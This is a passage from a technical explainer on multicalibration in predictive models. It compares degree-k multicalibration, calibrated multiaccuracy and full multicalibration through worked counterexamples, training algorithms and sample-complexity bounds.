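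| Share of images | Predicted | True |
|---|---|---|
| 1/8 | 0.2, 0.2, 0.5, 0.1 | 0.1, 0.1, 0.5, 0.3 |
| 1/8 | 0.2, 0.2, 0.1, 0.5 | 0.1, 0.1, 0.3, 0.5 |
| 1/4 | 0.2, 0.4, 0.2, 0.2 | 0.3, 0.3, 0.2, 0.2 |
| 1/4 | 0.4, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2 | 0.3, 0.3, 0.2, 0.2 |
| 1/4 | 0.4, 0.4, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0, 0 |

Each of the four classes is perfectly calibrated on its own. But images with a predicted 0.4 chance of showing an animal show one only 20% of the time, and images with a predicted 0.8 chance always show one. The degree-2 test with i = cat and j = dog is 0.01. In terms of the confusion matrix, the predictions imply that 9% of images are cats with the simulated label "dog", and the actual figure is 10%.

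There is also a multi-class version of the variance bound. Suppose that outcome i costs u_i, so that the predicted cost for a person is the sum of the u_i f_i. If the tests are exact, the predicted cost cannot vary more within a group than the true expected cost does, whatever the costs are. With a tolerance α, and costs whose squares add up to 1, the second moment has a slack of 2lα/μ_c. (The paper leaves out the division by μ_c.)

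### A predictor that passes degree 2 and misranks people

All these guarantees concern averages over a whole group, and a predictor can satisfy them while being wrong at every prediction it makes. For example, a hospital's model might give three predictions equally often, with all its patients in one group.

| Predicted risk | True rate | Error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.35 | +0.10 |
| 0.50 | 0.30 | −0.20 |
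| 0.75 | 0.85 | +0.10 |

The errors add up to zero, so the model is multiaccurate. The degree-2 test is exactly zero as well:

(0.25 × 0.10 − 0.50 × 0.20 + 0.75 × 0.10) / 3 = 0.

The errors cancel under any linear weight because the weight at 0.50 is halfway between its values at 0.25 and 0.75, and the error at 0.50 is twice as large as the other two and in the opposite direction. A regression of the outcome on the prediction therefore has intercept 0 and slope 1. But the ECE is (0.10 + 0.20 + 0.10)/3 = 0.133, and a patient with a score of 0.50 is at lower risk than one with a score of 0.25.

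Suppose treatment costs 0.4 and always prevents an event that would cost 1. The hospital should treat everyone whose risk is at least 0.4. If it relies on the scores, it treats the patients at 0.50, whose risk of 0.30 is too low to justify treatment, but not those at 0.25, whose risk is higher. If it can treat only two thirds of its patients and chooses them by score, it prevents 115 events per 300 patients, while the best choice would prevent 120.

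That is a modest loss, but the same pattern of errors can be two and a half times as large. If the true rates are 0.50, 0 and 1, the degree-1 and degree-2 tests are still exactly zero. Half the patients with a score of 0.25 now have the event, and none with a score of 0.50 do. Acting on the scores costs an average of 0.433 per patient, so the hospital would do better to ignore the model and treat everyone, which costs 0.40.

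### Why raising the degree is a slow remedy

In the model with true rates of 0.35, 0.30 and 0.85, degree 3 detects the problem only weakly, because the test with weight f² gives just 0.0042. The weight f³ gives 0.0063, f⁴ gives 0.0065, and higher powers give less. At a tolerance of 0.007, the model therefore passes at every degree. It fails at that tolerance with a 1-Lipschitz weight that is lowest at 0.50 and rises on both sides, which gives 0.0167, or with an interval marker, which gives 0.067.

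If the tests are exactly zero, on the other hand, a high enough degree does force calibration. Suppose that a group receives only m different predictions v₁, …, v_m, and let b_i be the error at v_i times the share of the population with that prediction in the group. The degree-m tests require

Σ b_i v_i^j = 0 for j = 0, 1, …, m − 1.

These are m linear equations in m unknowns. Their coefficients form a Vandermonde matrix, which is invertible whenever the v_i are all different, so every b_i must be zero. For the hospital's model, exact degree 3 would be enough.

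To see what happens with a tolerance, we can look for a polynomial that is 1 at one prediction and 0 at the others. It works as an interval marker for that prediction. With predictions of 0.25, 0.50 and 0.75, the polynomial that picks out 0.50 is

−16f² + 16f − 3.

The absolute values of its coefficients add up to 35, so passing the tests at tolerance α only limits the weighted error b at 0.50 to 35α. In general, the sum for the polynomial that picks out v_i is the product of (1 + v_j)/|v_i − v_j| over all the other predictions v_j. The denominators shrink quickly as predictions get closer together.

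| Predictions in the group | Largest coefficient sum | Tolerance that keeps every weighted error below 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25, 0.50, 0.75 | 35 | 0.0003 |
| 0.1, 0.3, …, 0.9 | 722 | 0.000014 |
| 0.05, 0.15, …, 0.95 | 11 million | 0.0000000009 |

A cleverer proof would not help, because for each row there are predictors that reach the bound. An extreme case for ten equally common predictions looks like this:

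| Prediction | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.35 | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0.65 | 0.75 | 0.85 | 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True rate | 0.054 | 0.118 | 0.379 | 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.95 | 0.621 | 0.882 | 0.946 |

The errors are proportional to 1, −9, 36, −84, 126, −126, 84, −36, 9 and −1, which are binomial coefficients with alternating signs. With equally spaced predictions, this pattern cancels every polynomial up to degree 8, just as 1, −2, 1 cancels every linear function. The predictor therefore passes degree 9 exactly. But 90% of the people with a score of 0.45 have the outcome, compared with 10% of those with a score of 0.55, and the ECE is 0.18. The degree-10 test value is about 0.0000001, and no power of f gives a test value above 0.0001.

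At a fixed tolerance, the hierarchy does not reach full multicalibration, because an interval's indicator function jumps from 0 to 1 and no polynomial can match a jump. Polynomials can approximate smooth weights: by Jackson's theorem, a polynomial of degree proportional to 1/ε can stay within ε of any 1-Lipschitz function. But its coefficients can be very large. For degree-n polynomials that stay between −1 and 1 on the range of predictions, the absolute values of the coefficients can sum to about 5.8^n/2. Smooth multicalibration implies degree-k multicalibration with the tolerance multiplied by only k − 1. Going from low-degree to smooth multicalibration can multiply the tolerance by a factor exponential in the degree of the approximating polynomial.

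Gopalan, Hu and Rothblum apply Jackson's theorem to the multi-class setting. They define a smoothed standard that covers yes/no questions about any set of labels, such as whether an image shows an animal, and check it with low-degree polynomials. For a fixed tolerance α, the running time is polynomial in the number of labels, but the exponent grows in proportion to 1/α.

The same weakness appears in very smooth tests that aren't polynomials. *A Unifying Theory of Distance from Calibration* (Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues, 2022) defines a predictor's distance from calibration as the smallest average change in its predictions that would make it perfectly calibrated, and examines which practical measures track this distance up to a fixed power. One such measure takes random pairs of people, multiplies their two errors by the similarity of their predictions u and v, averages the results and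 takes the square root. It tracks the distance with the Laplace similarity e^(−|u−v|) but not with the Gaussian similarity e^(−(u−v)²).

For the ten-value predictor, the Laplace measure is 0.018 and the Gaussian measure is about 0.00000004. The Gaussian curve is flat at the top, so neighbouring predictions count as nearly identical and their opposite errors almost cancel. The Laplace curve has a sharp peak, which preserves some of the difference between 0.45 and 0.55.

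The practical importance of this depends on whether real models make such errors. If a model is only overconfident, its errors go steadily from positive to negative as the prediction rises, and degree 2 detects them. The ten-value predictor is an artificial worst case. In the hospital's model, one bad score in the middle of the range is enough to produce an error that low degrees miss, which seems much more likely.

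### Neither standard contains the other

The XOR regression satisfies calibrated multiaccuracy but fails degree 2, and the hospital's model does the reverse, so neither standard implies the other. This is also true at higher degrees, since the ten-value predictor passes degree 9 and is still far from calibrated.

Requiring both standards at once is still weaker than requiring full multicalibration. Suppose two groups each make up half the population and receive the three predictions equally often.

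| Prediction | True rate, group A | True rate, group B | True rate, everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.35 | 0.15 | 0.25 |
| 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.50 |
| 0.75 | 0.85 | 0.65 | 0.75 |

The predictor is perfectly calibrated over the population and passes the degree-2 test exactly in both groups. Each group still has an ECE of 0.133 and a pair of scores in the wrong order.

In *How Global Calibration Strengthens Multiaccuracy*, Casacuberta and colleagues rank calibrated multiaccuracy above multiaccuracy and below multicalibration, and call it "the Goldilocks zone". Degree-2 multicalibration also lies between multiaccuracy and multicalibration, but neither it nor calibrated multiaccuracy implies the other.

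Unlike degree 2, calibrated multiaccuracy lets people trust the predictor's forecast of how well their decisions will turn out. The hospital model's scores imply an average cost of 0.35 per patient, because they put the event rate in the untreated third at a quarter, and treating each remaining patient costs 0.4. The actual average cost is 0.383, so the saving compared with treating everyone is 0.017 rather than the predicted 0.05.

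Casacuberta, Gopalan and colleagues (2026) prove in *Multigroup Fairness and Omniprediction* that a form of calibrated multiaccuracy is necessary for such forecasts to be right. The relevant condition, loss outcome indistinguishability, requires the difference in loss between following a rule c from C and acting on f to be nearly the same for real outcomes as for outcomes simulated from f.

The proof uses a neutral action, one whose loss does not depend on the outcome. For the hospital, treating a patient is neutral because it has a loss of 0.4 either way. When c is "treat everyone", real and simulated outcomes give c the same loss, so any discrepancy must come from acting on f. If the condition holds with tolerance α, the forecast loss of acting on f is within α of the truth, and by subtraction the forecast loss of every other rule in C is within 2α. For a given loss, these are the calibration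 and multiaccuracy tests already known to be sufficient. The hospital's decision needs a weight that jumps at 0.4, and with that weight the test gives 0.033.

Good decisions alone require much less. Casacuberta and colleagues consider an outcome that occurs when an odd number of random bits are 1, and a collection C whose functions each look at a single bit. Predicting 1/2 for everyone is as good as anything in C for every convex loss that doesn't change too fast. Raising the prediction to 1 for exactly those who have the outcome only moves predictions towards the truth, so no such loss can increase. The new predictor is therefore still an omnipredictor, and anyone who acts on it does at least as well as they would with the best rule in C. But it fails even degree 1, because its average prediction is 3/4 while only half the people have the outcome.

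## How a degree-k predictor is learned, and the computing it takes

Gopalan and colleagues give one algorithm for every standard in the weighted family. It starts from a constant prediction, looks for a test that fails, changes the predictions to bring that test closer to passing, and repeats until no test fails. The degree affects only the list of weights, so the same code can train for multiaccuracy, degree 2 or full multicalibration. Most of the computing goes into finding a failing test, because C may contain too many groups to check one by one.

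### Repairing one failing test at a time

For a yes/no outcome, the algorithm runs as follows.

1. Give everyone the prediction 1/2.
2. Take a weight w from the list and compute z = w(f(x)) · (y − f(x)) for each person in the training data.
3. Run a weak agnostic learner on the data with z in place of the label. If |E[c(x)·z]| exceeds α for some group in C, the learner must return a function c for which E[c(x)·z] is at least α/2. Otherwise it may report that it found nothing.
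4. If the learner returns a function c, replace f by f + η·c·w(f), where η is a small step size. Clip any prediction that has left the range from 0 to 1, and go back to step 2.
5. If the learner finds nothing for any of the weights, stop.

For degree k, the weights are 1, f, …, f^(k−1), so a full pass covers only k weights. The learner's method depends on C. If C consists of fifty named groups, the learner can compute an average for each and return the group with the largest. If C consists of small decision trees, it can fit a tree to z. The proof still works if the returned function lies outside C.

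Group functions are never negative, so where predictions are too high, the average E[c(x)·z] is below zero, and C may contain no function that makes it positive. Step 3 therefore has to run the learner twice for each weight, once on z and once on −z, and the algorithm subtracts the correction in the second case. In their paper on pseudorandomness, Dwork and colleagues handle negative averages by assuming that the family of tests includes the reverse of each test.

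### Why the loop ends

The proof tracks E[(f* − f)²], the mean squared distance between the predictions and the true probabilities. An update with c and w lowers it by

2η · E[(f* − f)·c·w(f)] − η² · E[(c·w(f))²].

The first average equals the value of the failing test, because labels average to f*, so it is at least α/2. The second is at most 1. Each update therefore reduces the squared distance by at least ηα − η², which is α²/4 when η = α/2. Clipping never increases this distance, because f* lies between 0 and 1. The initial constant prediction of 1/2 has a squared distance of at most 1/4 from f*, so there can be at most 1/α² updates.

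The published version covers l possible outcomes, and a weight may act on all of them at once, so the last term can reach η²l. With a step of α/(2l), each update lowers the squared distance by at least α²/(4l). Gopalan and his co-authors bound the starting distance by 2, which allows at most 8l/α² updates, or 16/α² for a yes/no outcome. The direct calculation gives a limit one-sixteenth as large because it tracks one probability instead of two and uses a tighter bound on the starting distance.

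Neither bound depends on the size of C or on the degree. A higher degree only adds calls to the learner, up to 2k per update counting both signs.

The squared distance to f* can't be measured, but the mean squared error on the labels differs from it by a fixed amount, so each update lowers both equally. The loop can therefore start from an existing model instead of a constant prediction and, apart from sampling error, never make that model less accurate overall.

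### Repairing the XOR regression

In the XOR example, the regression ranks the people with x₁ = 1 backwards, and the value of the quadratic test on that group is −1/27 (about −0.037). The loop would stop immediately at α = 0.1, so this example uses α = 0.03.

The test value is negative, so the update subtracts η·f from each prediction in the group. Since f(1,1) is twice f(1,0), it falls by twice as much. With the fixed step η = α/2 = 0.015, f(1,1) falls by 0.01 and f(1,0) by 0.005. The squared error falls most when the step equals the size of the test value divided by E[(c·w(f))²], which can also be estimated from the data. Here that step is (1/27)/(5/54) = 0.4, and the table uses steps chosen this way.

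| | f(0,0) | f(0,1) | f(1,0) | f(1,1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regression | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| After weight f on x₁ = 1 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| After weight 1 on x₁ = 1 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| After weight f on x₁ = 0 | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| After weight 1 on x₁ = 0 | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| After 35 updates | 0.08 | 0.92 | 0.76 | 0.17 |
| True probabilities | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

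The first update lowers the group's average prediction to 0.3 although half the group has the outcome, so the predictor now fails the multiaccuracy test it passed before. The second update fixes this by raising both predictions by 0.2. Together the two updates leave the average unchanged at 0.5 and shrink the backwards gap from 0.33 to 0.20.

If the loop keeps repairing degree-1 failures first, one possible run passes all eight tests after 35 updates. By then the ranking inside the group is correct. The published limit for this tolerance is about 17,800 updates.

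### What the limits say about full multicalibration

We can also guarantee degree-2 multicalibration by training for full multicalibration and converting the tolerance. The table compares three ways to get this degree-2 guarantee at α = 0.1, using the published limit of 16 divided by the square of the tolerance.

| Weights in the loop | Tolerance needed | Most updates | Most learner calls per update |
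|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and f | 0.1 | 1,600 | 4 |
| Ten intervals | 0.01 | 160,000 | 20 |
| Twenty intervals | 0.0025 | 2.56 million | 40 |

The last row uses the general conversion through smooth multicalibration, which Gopalan and colleagues use to compare the standards. It covers every smooth weight, so it is stricter than degree 2 requires. The middle row uses a conversion tailored to degree 2. Replacing f with the midpoint of its interval changes the quadratic test by at most 0.05, and the ten midpoints add up to 5, so interval errors of 0.01 contribute at most another 0.05. The fairer ratio of updates is therefore 100 to 1 rather than 1,600 to 1.

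These are all upper bounds, so full multicalibration may not take that long. An interval update changes the predictions of relatively few people, which would allow a larger step than the proof assumes.

A tolerance of 0.1 is also too loose to be very useful, because the variance bound then excludes nothing even for the whole population. Limiting the slack in the variance bound to 0.1 for a group with a fifth of the population requires α = 0.005, which raises the limit to 640,000 updates, or 40,000 by the direct calculation.

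The number of updates also affects how much computing each prediction takes. The finished predictor is a list of corrections, and predicting for a new person means applying them in order, evaluating one group function each time. Dwork and her co-authors show that the number of evaluations can't be much smaller in the worst case for predictors that use the tests only as black boxes, and only on the person in question. For some families of tests, such a predictor needs on the order of l/ε² evaluations at tolerance ε, even for multiaccuracy.

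### Why regression stops at degree 1

Multiaccuracy needs no special loop, because fitting a weighted sum of the functions in C by least-squares or logistic regression achieves it. Standard regression or gradient-boosting software can do the fitting. The loop with the single weight 1 is a crude version of the same fit, since each update adds a multiple of some function c in C.

Weighting a correction by f takes the predictor outside this class of models, because if f is a weighted sum of group functions, c·f contains products of them. In the XOR example, the regression is f = (1 + x₂)/3, and the first correction subtracts 0.4·x₁(1 + x₂)/3. This introduces an x₁x₂ term, which the regression lacks and the true probabilities, x₁ + x₂ − 2x₁x₂, include.

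One could instead put every pairwise product into the regression from the start. With fifty groups this adds 1,225 terms, whereas the loop adds only the products that come up in failing tests. Including every pair still wouldn't guarantee degree 2, because further updates with weight f can bring in products of three or more groups.

There is a deeper reason why fitting a regression is not enough. The average of two multiaccurate predictors is multiaccurate, but the corresponding statement for degree 2 is false. In the population with true probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3, both the true probabilities and the constant 0.5 pass exactly. Their average predicts 0.6 and 0.4, and its quadratic test is

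0.5 × 0.6 × 0.1 − 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.01.

The minimisers of a convex function always form a convex set, so no convex loss can have exactly the degree-2 predictors as its minimisers.

### Other ways to update

The additive correction in step 4 is one of several rules that would work. Dwork and colleagues analyse these rules together using no-regret learning, a theory of repeated decisions. In each round, a player picks a probability for each outcome and then suffers a loss that an opponent has chosen. A no-regret rule guarantees that the player's average loss is close to that of the best fixed choice in hindsight.

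The algorithm runs a separate copy of the rule for every person, with losses set by the failing test. When a test fails by more than ε, the predictions in that round did worse, by more than ε on average, than the real outcomes would have done as fixed choices. If this happened in every round, it would contradict the guarantee, so there must be a round in which no test fails.

The additive rule is projected gradient descent, and with l outcomes it needs at most 2l/ε² updates. Multiplicative weights, which scale each probability up or down and then renormalise, need at most 2·ln(l)/ε². For 1,000 outcomes, that is 2,000/ε² updates compared with about 14/ε². For a yes/no outcome, the multiplicative rule adds η·c·w(f) to the log-odds of the prediction, so predictions stay between 0 and 1. If the only weight used is w(f) = 1, this rule builds up a logistic regression, just as the additive rule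 builds up a linear one.

For low-degree tests, however, the multiplicative rule loses most of its advantage. The factor l in the additive limit comes from tests that involve all the outcomes at once. Each degree-k test described earlier concerns the error on a single outcome, so the same additive proof gives a limit of 1/ε² regardless of the number of outcomes.

The additive rule is also safer when the loop starts from an existing model. Its limit depends on the squared distance between that model and the truth, which is never large. The multiplicative rule's limit depends on the Kullback–Leibler divergence. If the model gives probability 0 to something that can happen, that divergence is infinite, and the rule cannot correct the 0 because it only scales probabilities.

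### Two players

*A Unifying Perspective on Multicalibration*, by Haghtalab, Jordan and Zhao, treats the opponent as a player too, so one player proposes predictors and the other proposes tests. The paper studies full multicalibration with intervals, but the part of the argument about the predicting player does not depend on the form of the weight, so powers of f would work equally well.

In one version, the testing player responds to the current predictor with a test that reveals close to the largest error any test could. Finding this test takes one call per round to an agnostic learning oracle, which is a stronger tool than a weak learner because it must come close to the best test available. After about ln(l)/ε² rounds, at least one of the proposed predictors is good, and a final check on fresh data identifies it.

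In the other version, the testing player also follows a no-regret rule. It keeps a weight on every test and raises the weights of the failing ones. This requires no search, but every test has to be listed. The result is a randomised predictor, which picks a round at random and uses that round's prediction. Averaging the predictions instead could fail, for the same reason that the average of two degree-2 predictors can.

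The choice of rule affected the error on census data with about 130 groups. After 50 rounds against a best-responding tester, the multicalibration error on held-out people was 0.083 with gradient descent and 0.064 with a multiplicative rule called Hedge. When both players used an optimistic variant of Hedge, the final predictor's error was 0.027. Haghtalab and colleagues have no theory for that last result, because their guarantee covers the random mixture and not the final predictor alone. They suggest that the steadier testing player may act as regularisation.

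### Keeping a list of every test

The 2026 method of Noarov and Roth also keeps a weight for every test and for its negative. A test's weight grows exponentially with its accumulated error. In each round, the method takes the weighted sum of the tests, which gives a combined test that depends on the features x and a possible prediction v. For each x, it then chooses predictions for which the combined test cannot be large, whatever the true probability is.

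For degree 2, this choice is simple. The combined test at x multiplies the error by A + B·v, where A and B are weighted sums over the groups that contain x. If A + B·v is zero for some v between 0 and 1, predicting that v makes the combined test zero. If it is positive throughout, predicting 0 is safe because the prediction can't be too high, and if it is negative throughout, predicting 1 is safe. Interval weights jump as v changes, so the multiplier may change sign without being zero, and the method then has to randomise between predictions.

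The average over rounds is still a randomised predictor, even at degree 2. Noarov and Roth turn it into a fixed one by dividing the possible features into cells and making one random draw per cell.

Fifty groups at degree 2 give a list of 200 entries, counting both signs. If C instead contains a group for every combination of values of any four of 100 yes/no attributes, there are about 63 million groups and 251 million entries, and each round has to update all of them. Full multicalibration needs an even longer list, because measuring the ECE within a group takes one test for every pattern of signs over the prediction values, or about a million tests per group with twenty values. Noarov and Roth show that the weights factor into one number per group and value, which avoids storing a weight for every pattern, but the running time still grows with the number of groups.

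| Method | How it finds failing tests | Predictor |
|---|---|---|
| Boosting loop, Gopalan and colleagues | Weak learner | Fixed |
| No-regret updates, Dwork and colleagues | Weak learner, or a pass through the full list | Fixed |
| Best-responding tester, Haghtalab and colleagues | Agnostic learning oracle | Fixed |
| Two no-regret players, Haghtalab and colleagues | Weights on the full list | Randomised |
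| Exponential weights, Noarov and Roth | Weights on the full list | Fixed after rounding |

### The search that remains

If C is too large to list, the computation required depends on the learner for C. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues proved that full multicalibration over C is as hard as weak agnostic learning of C. A weak agnostic learner is enough to run the loop, and any efficient algorithm for producing multicalibrated predictors yields such a learner.

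Degree 2 has the same limitation, since it too yields a weak learner. If noisy parities are as hard to learn as researchers believe, both standards are computationally infeasible for them, and so is multiaccuracy. Lowering the degree means fewer and less precise searches, but searching a hard class is still hard.

In practice the learner is usually a heuristic, such as a regression or a shallow tree fitted to the weighted errors. If it finds no failing test, there may still be a failing group that it missed.

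## How many labelled examples each degree needs

In 2022, Gopalan and colleagues needed on the order of 1/α⁴ labelled examples to learn a degree-k predictor at tolerance α. To get the same guarantee for a yes/no outcome by training for full multicalibration, they needed 1/α⁸. Results from 2026 have replaced both figures. Degree k now takes about 1/α² examples, as multiaccuracy does, and full multicalibration takes about 1/α³ or 1/α² depending on how one measures its error. ("About" leaves out constants and logarithmic factors here, and work on this question usually writes ε for the tolerance.)

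### Where the fourth and eighth powers came from

The average of n labels typically misses the true average by about 1/√n, so distinguishing a test value of α from zero takes about 1/α² examples. The boosting loop may make on the order of 1/α² updates, and each one requires a search for a failing test. Reusing the same examples is risky because the predictor now depends on them. If a group happened to repay more often in the sample than in the population, the loop raises the group's predictions, and the group passes on the sample but fails on everyone else. In the 2022 analysis, the loop therefore draws a fresh sample for every update, which brings the total to about 1/α² × 1/α² = 1/α⁴ examples.

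The eighth power arises because guaranteeing degree k through interval tests requires running the loop at a tolerance of order α², and the fourth power of 1/α² is 1/α⁸. Smooth multicalibration falls in between, at 1/α⁵. Gopalan and his co-authors note that even at the loose tolerance of 0.25, training directly for a low degree uses over 200 times fewer examples than going through interval tests. At 0.05, the ratio is 160,000.

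These are upper bounds from one proof technique, and the paper claims no lower bounds. It also describes a variant that needs only about 1/α³ examples. This variant adds random noise to the choice of the failing test, so that no one person's data has much influence on it, which makes it safe to reuse the examples. However, the method has to go through every group. The paper also cites a game-theoretic algorithm by Varun Gupta and others that needs 1/β² examples for interval tests at tolerance β, if every group has a substantial share of the population. With β of order α², this is still 1/α⁴ examples, even if the aim is only multiaccuracy. Gopalan and colleagues asked whether the same approach could reduce the number for low degrees to 1/α².

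### One example per round

It can, and the result is more general than the question. Noarov and Roth consider tests of the form

E[a(x, f(x)) · (f(x) − y)],

where a is any function of the features and the prediction with values between −1 and 1. Given a finite list A of such tests, they learn a fixed predictor that passes all of them at tolerance ε from about log|A|/ε² examples, with probability at least 2/3. Degree k is the special case a = c(x)f(x)^j. It has k|C| tests, so it takes about

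(log|C| + log k)/ε²

examples. The paper applies its theorem to omniprediction and not to low degrees, but the substitution is all that the application requires. If C is infinite, one can run the method on a finite set of functions that approximates it, and a measure of the complexity of C replaces log|C|.

The exponent on 1/ε cannot be lower than 2, even at degree 1. If C contains the whole population, the average prediction must be within ε of the outcome rate, and estimating a rate that precisely takes on the order of 1/ε² labels.

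The improvement over the 2022 result comes from the exponential-weights method, which uses one example per round instead of a whole sample. The standard guarantee for exponential weights keeps the largest average test value over T rounds below about √(log|A|/T). The method fixes each round's predictor before drawing that round's example, so the averages carry over to the population with an error of the same size. Setting √(log|A|/T) equal to ε gives about log|A|/ε² examples.

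Randomised predictors had already reached this exponent for interval tests. According to *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration*, the game-based method of Haghtalab, Jordan and Zhao needs on the order of (log|C| + log λ)/ε² examples for λ intervals. Their argument for the predicting player also works for powers of f.

The degree has little effect on the number of examples needed. Suppose we check a finished predictor on fresh data and want to estimate N test values to within α with 95% confidence. By Hoeffding's inequality, 2·ln(40N)/α² examples are enough. With fifty groups and α = 0.05, that is about 6,100 examples for multiaccuracy and 6,600 for degree 2.

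The tolerance α has a far larger effect on the number of examples needed. To limit the slack in the variance bound to 0.01 for a group with a fifth of the population, we needed α = 0.0005, which makes 1/α² equal to 4 million. A calculation for this group alone gives a smaller number. If the mean squared error inside the group is 0.2, the multiaccuracy test has a standard error of about 0.2/√n with n examples, so 640,000 examples reduce it to half the tolerance.

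### Fixing the random choices

Averaging over rounds produces a randomised predictor, and making it deterministic without extra examples was an open problem until June 2026. Noarov and Roth illustrate the difficulty with two equally common types of people, the first of which never has the outcome and the second of which always does. A predictor gives the first type a prediction of 1/3 with probability 2/3, and a prediction of 2/3 otherwise. It gives the second type the same two predictions with the probabilities swapped.

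A third of the people who get a prediction of 1/3 have the outcome, and so do two thirds of those who get 2/3, so the predictor is perfectly calibrated and passes at every degree. Now suppose we draw one prediction at random for each type and keep it. If both types get the same value, the average prediction is off by 1/6. If the first type gets 1/3 and the second gets 2/3, the average is right but the quadratic test comes to 1/18. With the values reversed, it comes to −1/9. Every draw therefore fails at a tolerance of 0.05.

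The learner can handle very rare types, because the random draws average out over many of them, and very common types, because it can estimate their outcome rates directly. Treating these two kinds separately leaves out the types in between. For full multicalibration at ε = 0.05, ignoring constants, these are types with between 0.0125% and 5% of the population, which are too common for averaging and too rare for direct estimation.

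Noarov and Roth close the gap by using the sample to estimate each type's outcome rate. A type that makes up a share p of the population appears about np times among n examples, which gives a confidence interval for its outcome rate about 1/√(np) wide. The method restricts the type's predictions to values near this interval. Drawing one of these predictions at random then adds a variance of roughly p² × 1/(np) = p/n. Since the shares add up to at most 1, the total variance is at most about 1/n. Fixing the draws therefore adds an error of about √(log|A|/n), the same size as the sampling error. Types that appear at most once get no useful interval, so the method makes one draw for each cell of similar people and keeps the cells small enough that the total variance stays low.

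### Full multicalibration measured by ECE

The same theorem explains why full multicalibration takes more examples. Since the ECE needs one test for every pattern of signs over the K prediction values, |C| groups give a list of |C|·2^K tests, whose logarithm is about 0.7K + log|C|. Rounding predictions to a grid adds an error of up to half the spacing, so K has to be of order 1/ε. The number of examples becomes about

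(1/ε + log|C|)/ε²,

or 1/ε³ when C is not too large.

Earlier methods needed many more labelled examples. The table shows how many each needed for an ECE of ε in every group, using conversions from *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* and from Noarov and Roth.

| Method | Examples, up to logarithms | Predictor |
|---|---|---|
| Interval training, Gopalan and colleagues | 1/ε⁸ | Fixed |
| Original algorithm, Hébert-Johnson and colleagues | 1/ε⁷ | Fixed |
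| Game-based method, Haghtalab and colleagues | 1/ε⁶ | Fixed |
| Game-based method, Haghtalab and colleagues | 1/ε⁴ | Randomised |
| Online method from 2025, averaged over rounds | 1/ε³ | Randomised |
| Noarov and Roth | 1/ε³ | Fixed |

The improvement from 1/ε⁴ to 1/ε³ came from bounding the errors more tightly. If each of K intervals may be off by 1/√n, the errors can add up to K/√n, and keeping that below ε takes K²/ε² examples. But if the predictions are spread evenly, each interval receives 1/K of the people, so its contribution to the average is uncertain by only about 1/√(nK). The total is then √(K/n), and K/ε² examples are enough to keep it below ε.

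*The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* proves that no method, even a randomised one, can improve on 1/ε³ by more than logarithmic factors. The proof uses m equally common types of people, with m slightly below 1/ε. Their true probabilities rise in steps from type to type, and shifts of order 1/m in these steps encode a hidden string of bits.

Because the staircase rises, any prediction value v is too high for the types before some cut-off and too low for the types after it. These errors could cancel over the whole population, so the proof constructs a small collection of groups whose weighted combinations approximate every such cut-off and can separate the overestimates from the underestimates. If the ECE is small in every group, the predictions are then close to the true probabilities for most types. The average distance is at most the ECE times a factor of order log m.

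Predictions with an ECE of ε are accurate enough to recover the hidden string. The number of possible strings is exponential in m, so the labels have to supply about m bits. Two staircases differ by only about 1/m at each type, so one label supplies only about 1/m² bits towards telling them apart. Recovering the string therefore takes about m³ labels. Roughly, this is because estimating one probability to within 1/m takes m² labels, and there are m probabilities to estimate.

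The argument requires enough groups to approximate every cut-off, and some power of log(1/ε) is sufficient. For a fixed number of groups, full multicalibration takes fewer examples. The groups divide the population into at most 2^|C| cells of people with the same memberships (eight cells for three groups), and predicting the observed outcome rate in each cell takes about 2^|C|/ε² examples. It is still an open question how the number of examples required grows between a fixed number of groups and a power of log(1/ε).

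An ECE of ε in every group implies degree-k multicalibration at tolerance ε, because a weight between 0 and 1 cannot raise a test value above the sum of the absolute biases. The conversion loses no tolerance, so this comparison is fairer than the one from 2022. At ε = 0.05, 1/ε³ is 8,000 and 1/ε² is 400, a ratio of 20 before constants and logarithms. The 2022 bounds gave a ratio of 160,000.

### Other ways to measure the error

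If we judge full multicalibration by its worst interval, as Gopalan and colleagues do, the difference in the exponent disappears. With λ intervals there are λ|C| tests, and about (log|C| + log λ)/ε² examples are enough. But this guarantee is much weaker than a small ECE, because interval errors in the same direction add up. Keeping their sum small requires a smaller tolerance, and therefore the extra examples again.

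A better list uses thresholds. For each group and each value θ, test the average error among the group's members with a prediction above θ. Since

f^j = ∫₀¹ jθ^(j−1) · 1{f > θ} dθ

and the factors jθ^(j−1) integrate to 1, the test with weight f^j is an average of threshold tests. Passing the threshold tests at tolerance α therefore implies every degree at tolerance α. It also implies the smooth tests and the interval tests at 2α, because a smooth weight between 0 and 1 is a constant plus steps of total height at most 1, and an interval marker is the difference of two thresholds.

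Noarov and Roth's predictions lie on a grid of order 1/ε values, so only that many thresholds matter. The list then needs about (log|C| + log(1/ε))/ε² examples, barely more than degree 2 needs. For panprediction, which rests on the same tests within groups, Balakrishnan and others had already reached 1/ε² with randomised predictors. So for yes/no outcomes, low degrees no longer save many examples compared with this much stronger standard, but they still need fewer searches when C is too large to list.

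The next table shows how many examples are enough to check a finished predictor at a tolerance of 0.05, again calculated from Hoeffding's inequality. The larger collection in the table is the one described earlier, built from any four of 100 yes/no attributes.

| Standard | Tests per group | 50 groups | 63 million groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiaccuracy | 1 | 6,100 | 17,300 |
| Degree 2 | 2 | 6,600 | 17,900 |
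| Degree 5 | 5 | 7,400 | 18,600 |
| Twenty thresholds | 20 | 8,500 | 19,700 |
| ECE with twenty prediction values | 2²⁰ | 17,200 | 28,400 |

Here ECE takes 2.6 times as many examples as degree 2 with fifty groups, but only 1.6 times as many with 63 million, because every standard needs more examples as C grows. The learning bounds have the same form with larger constants, so the ratio of 20 probably overstates the gap at this tolerance, though the gap widens as the tolerance shrinks. Noarov and Roth leave the constant in their theorem unspecified, so the theorem gives a rate of growth but can't be used to plan a sample size.

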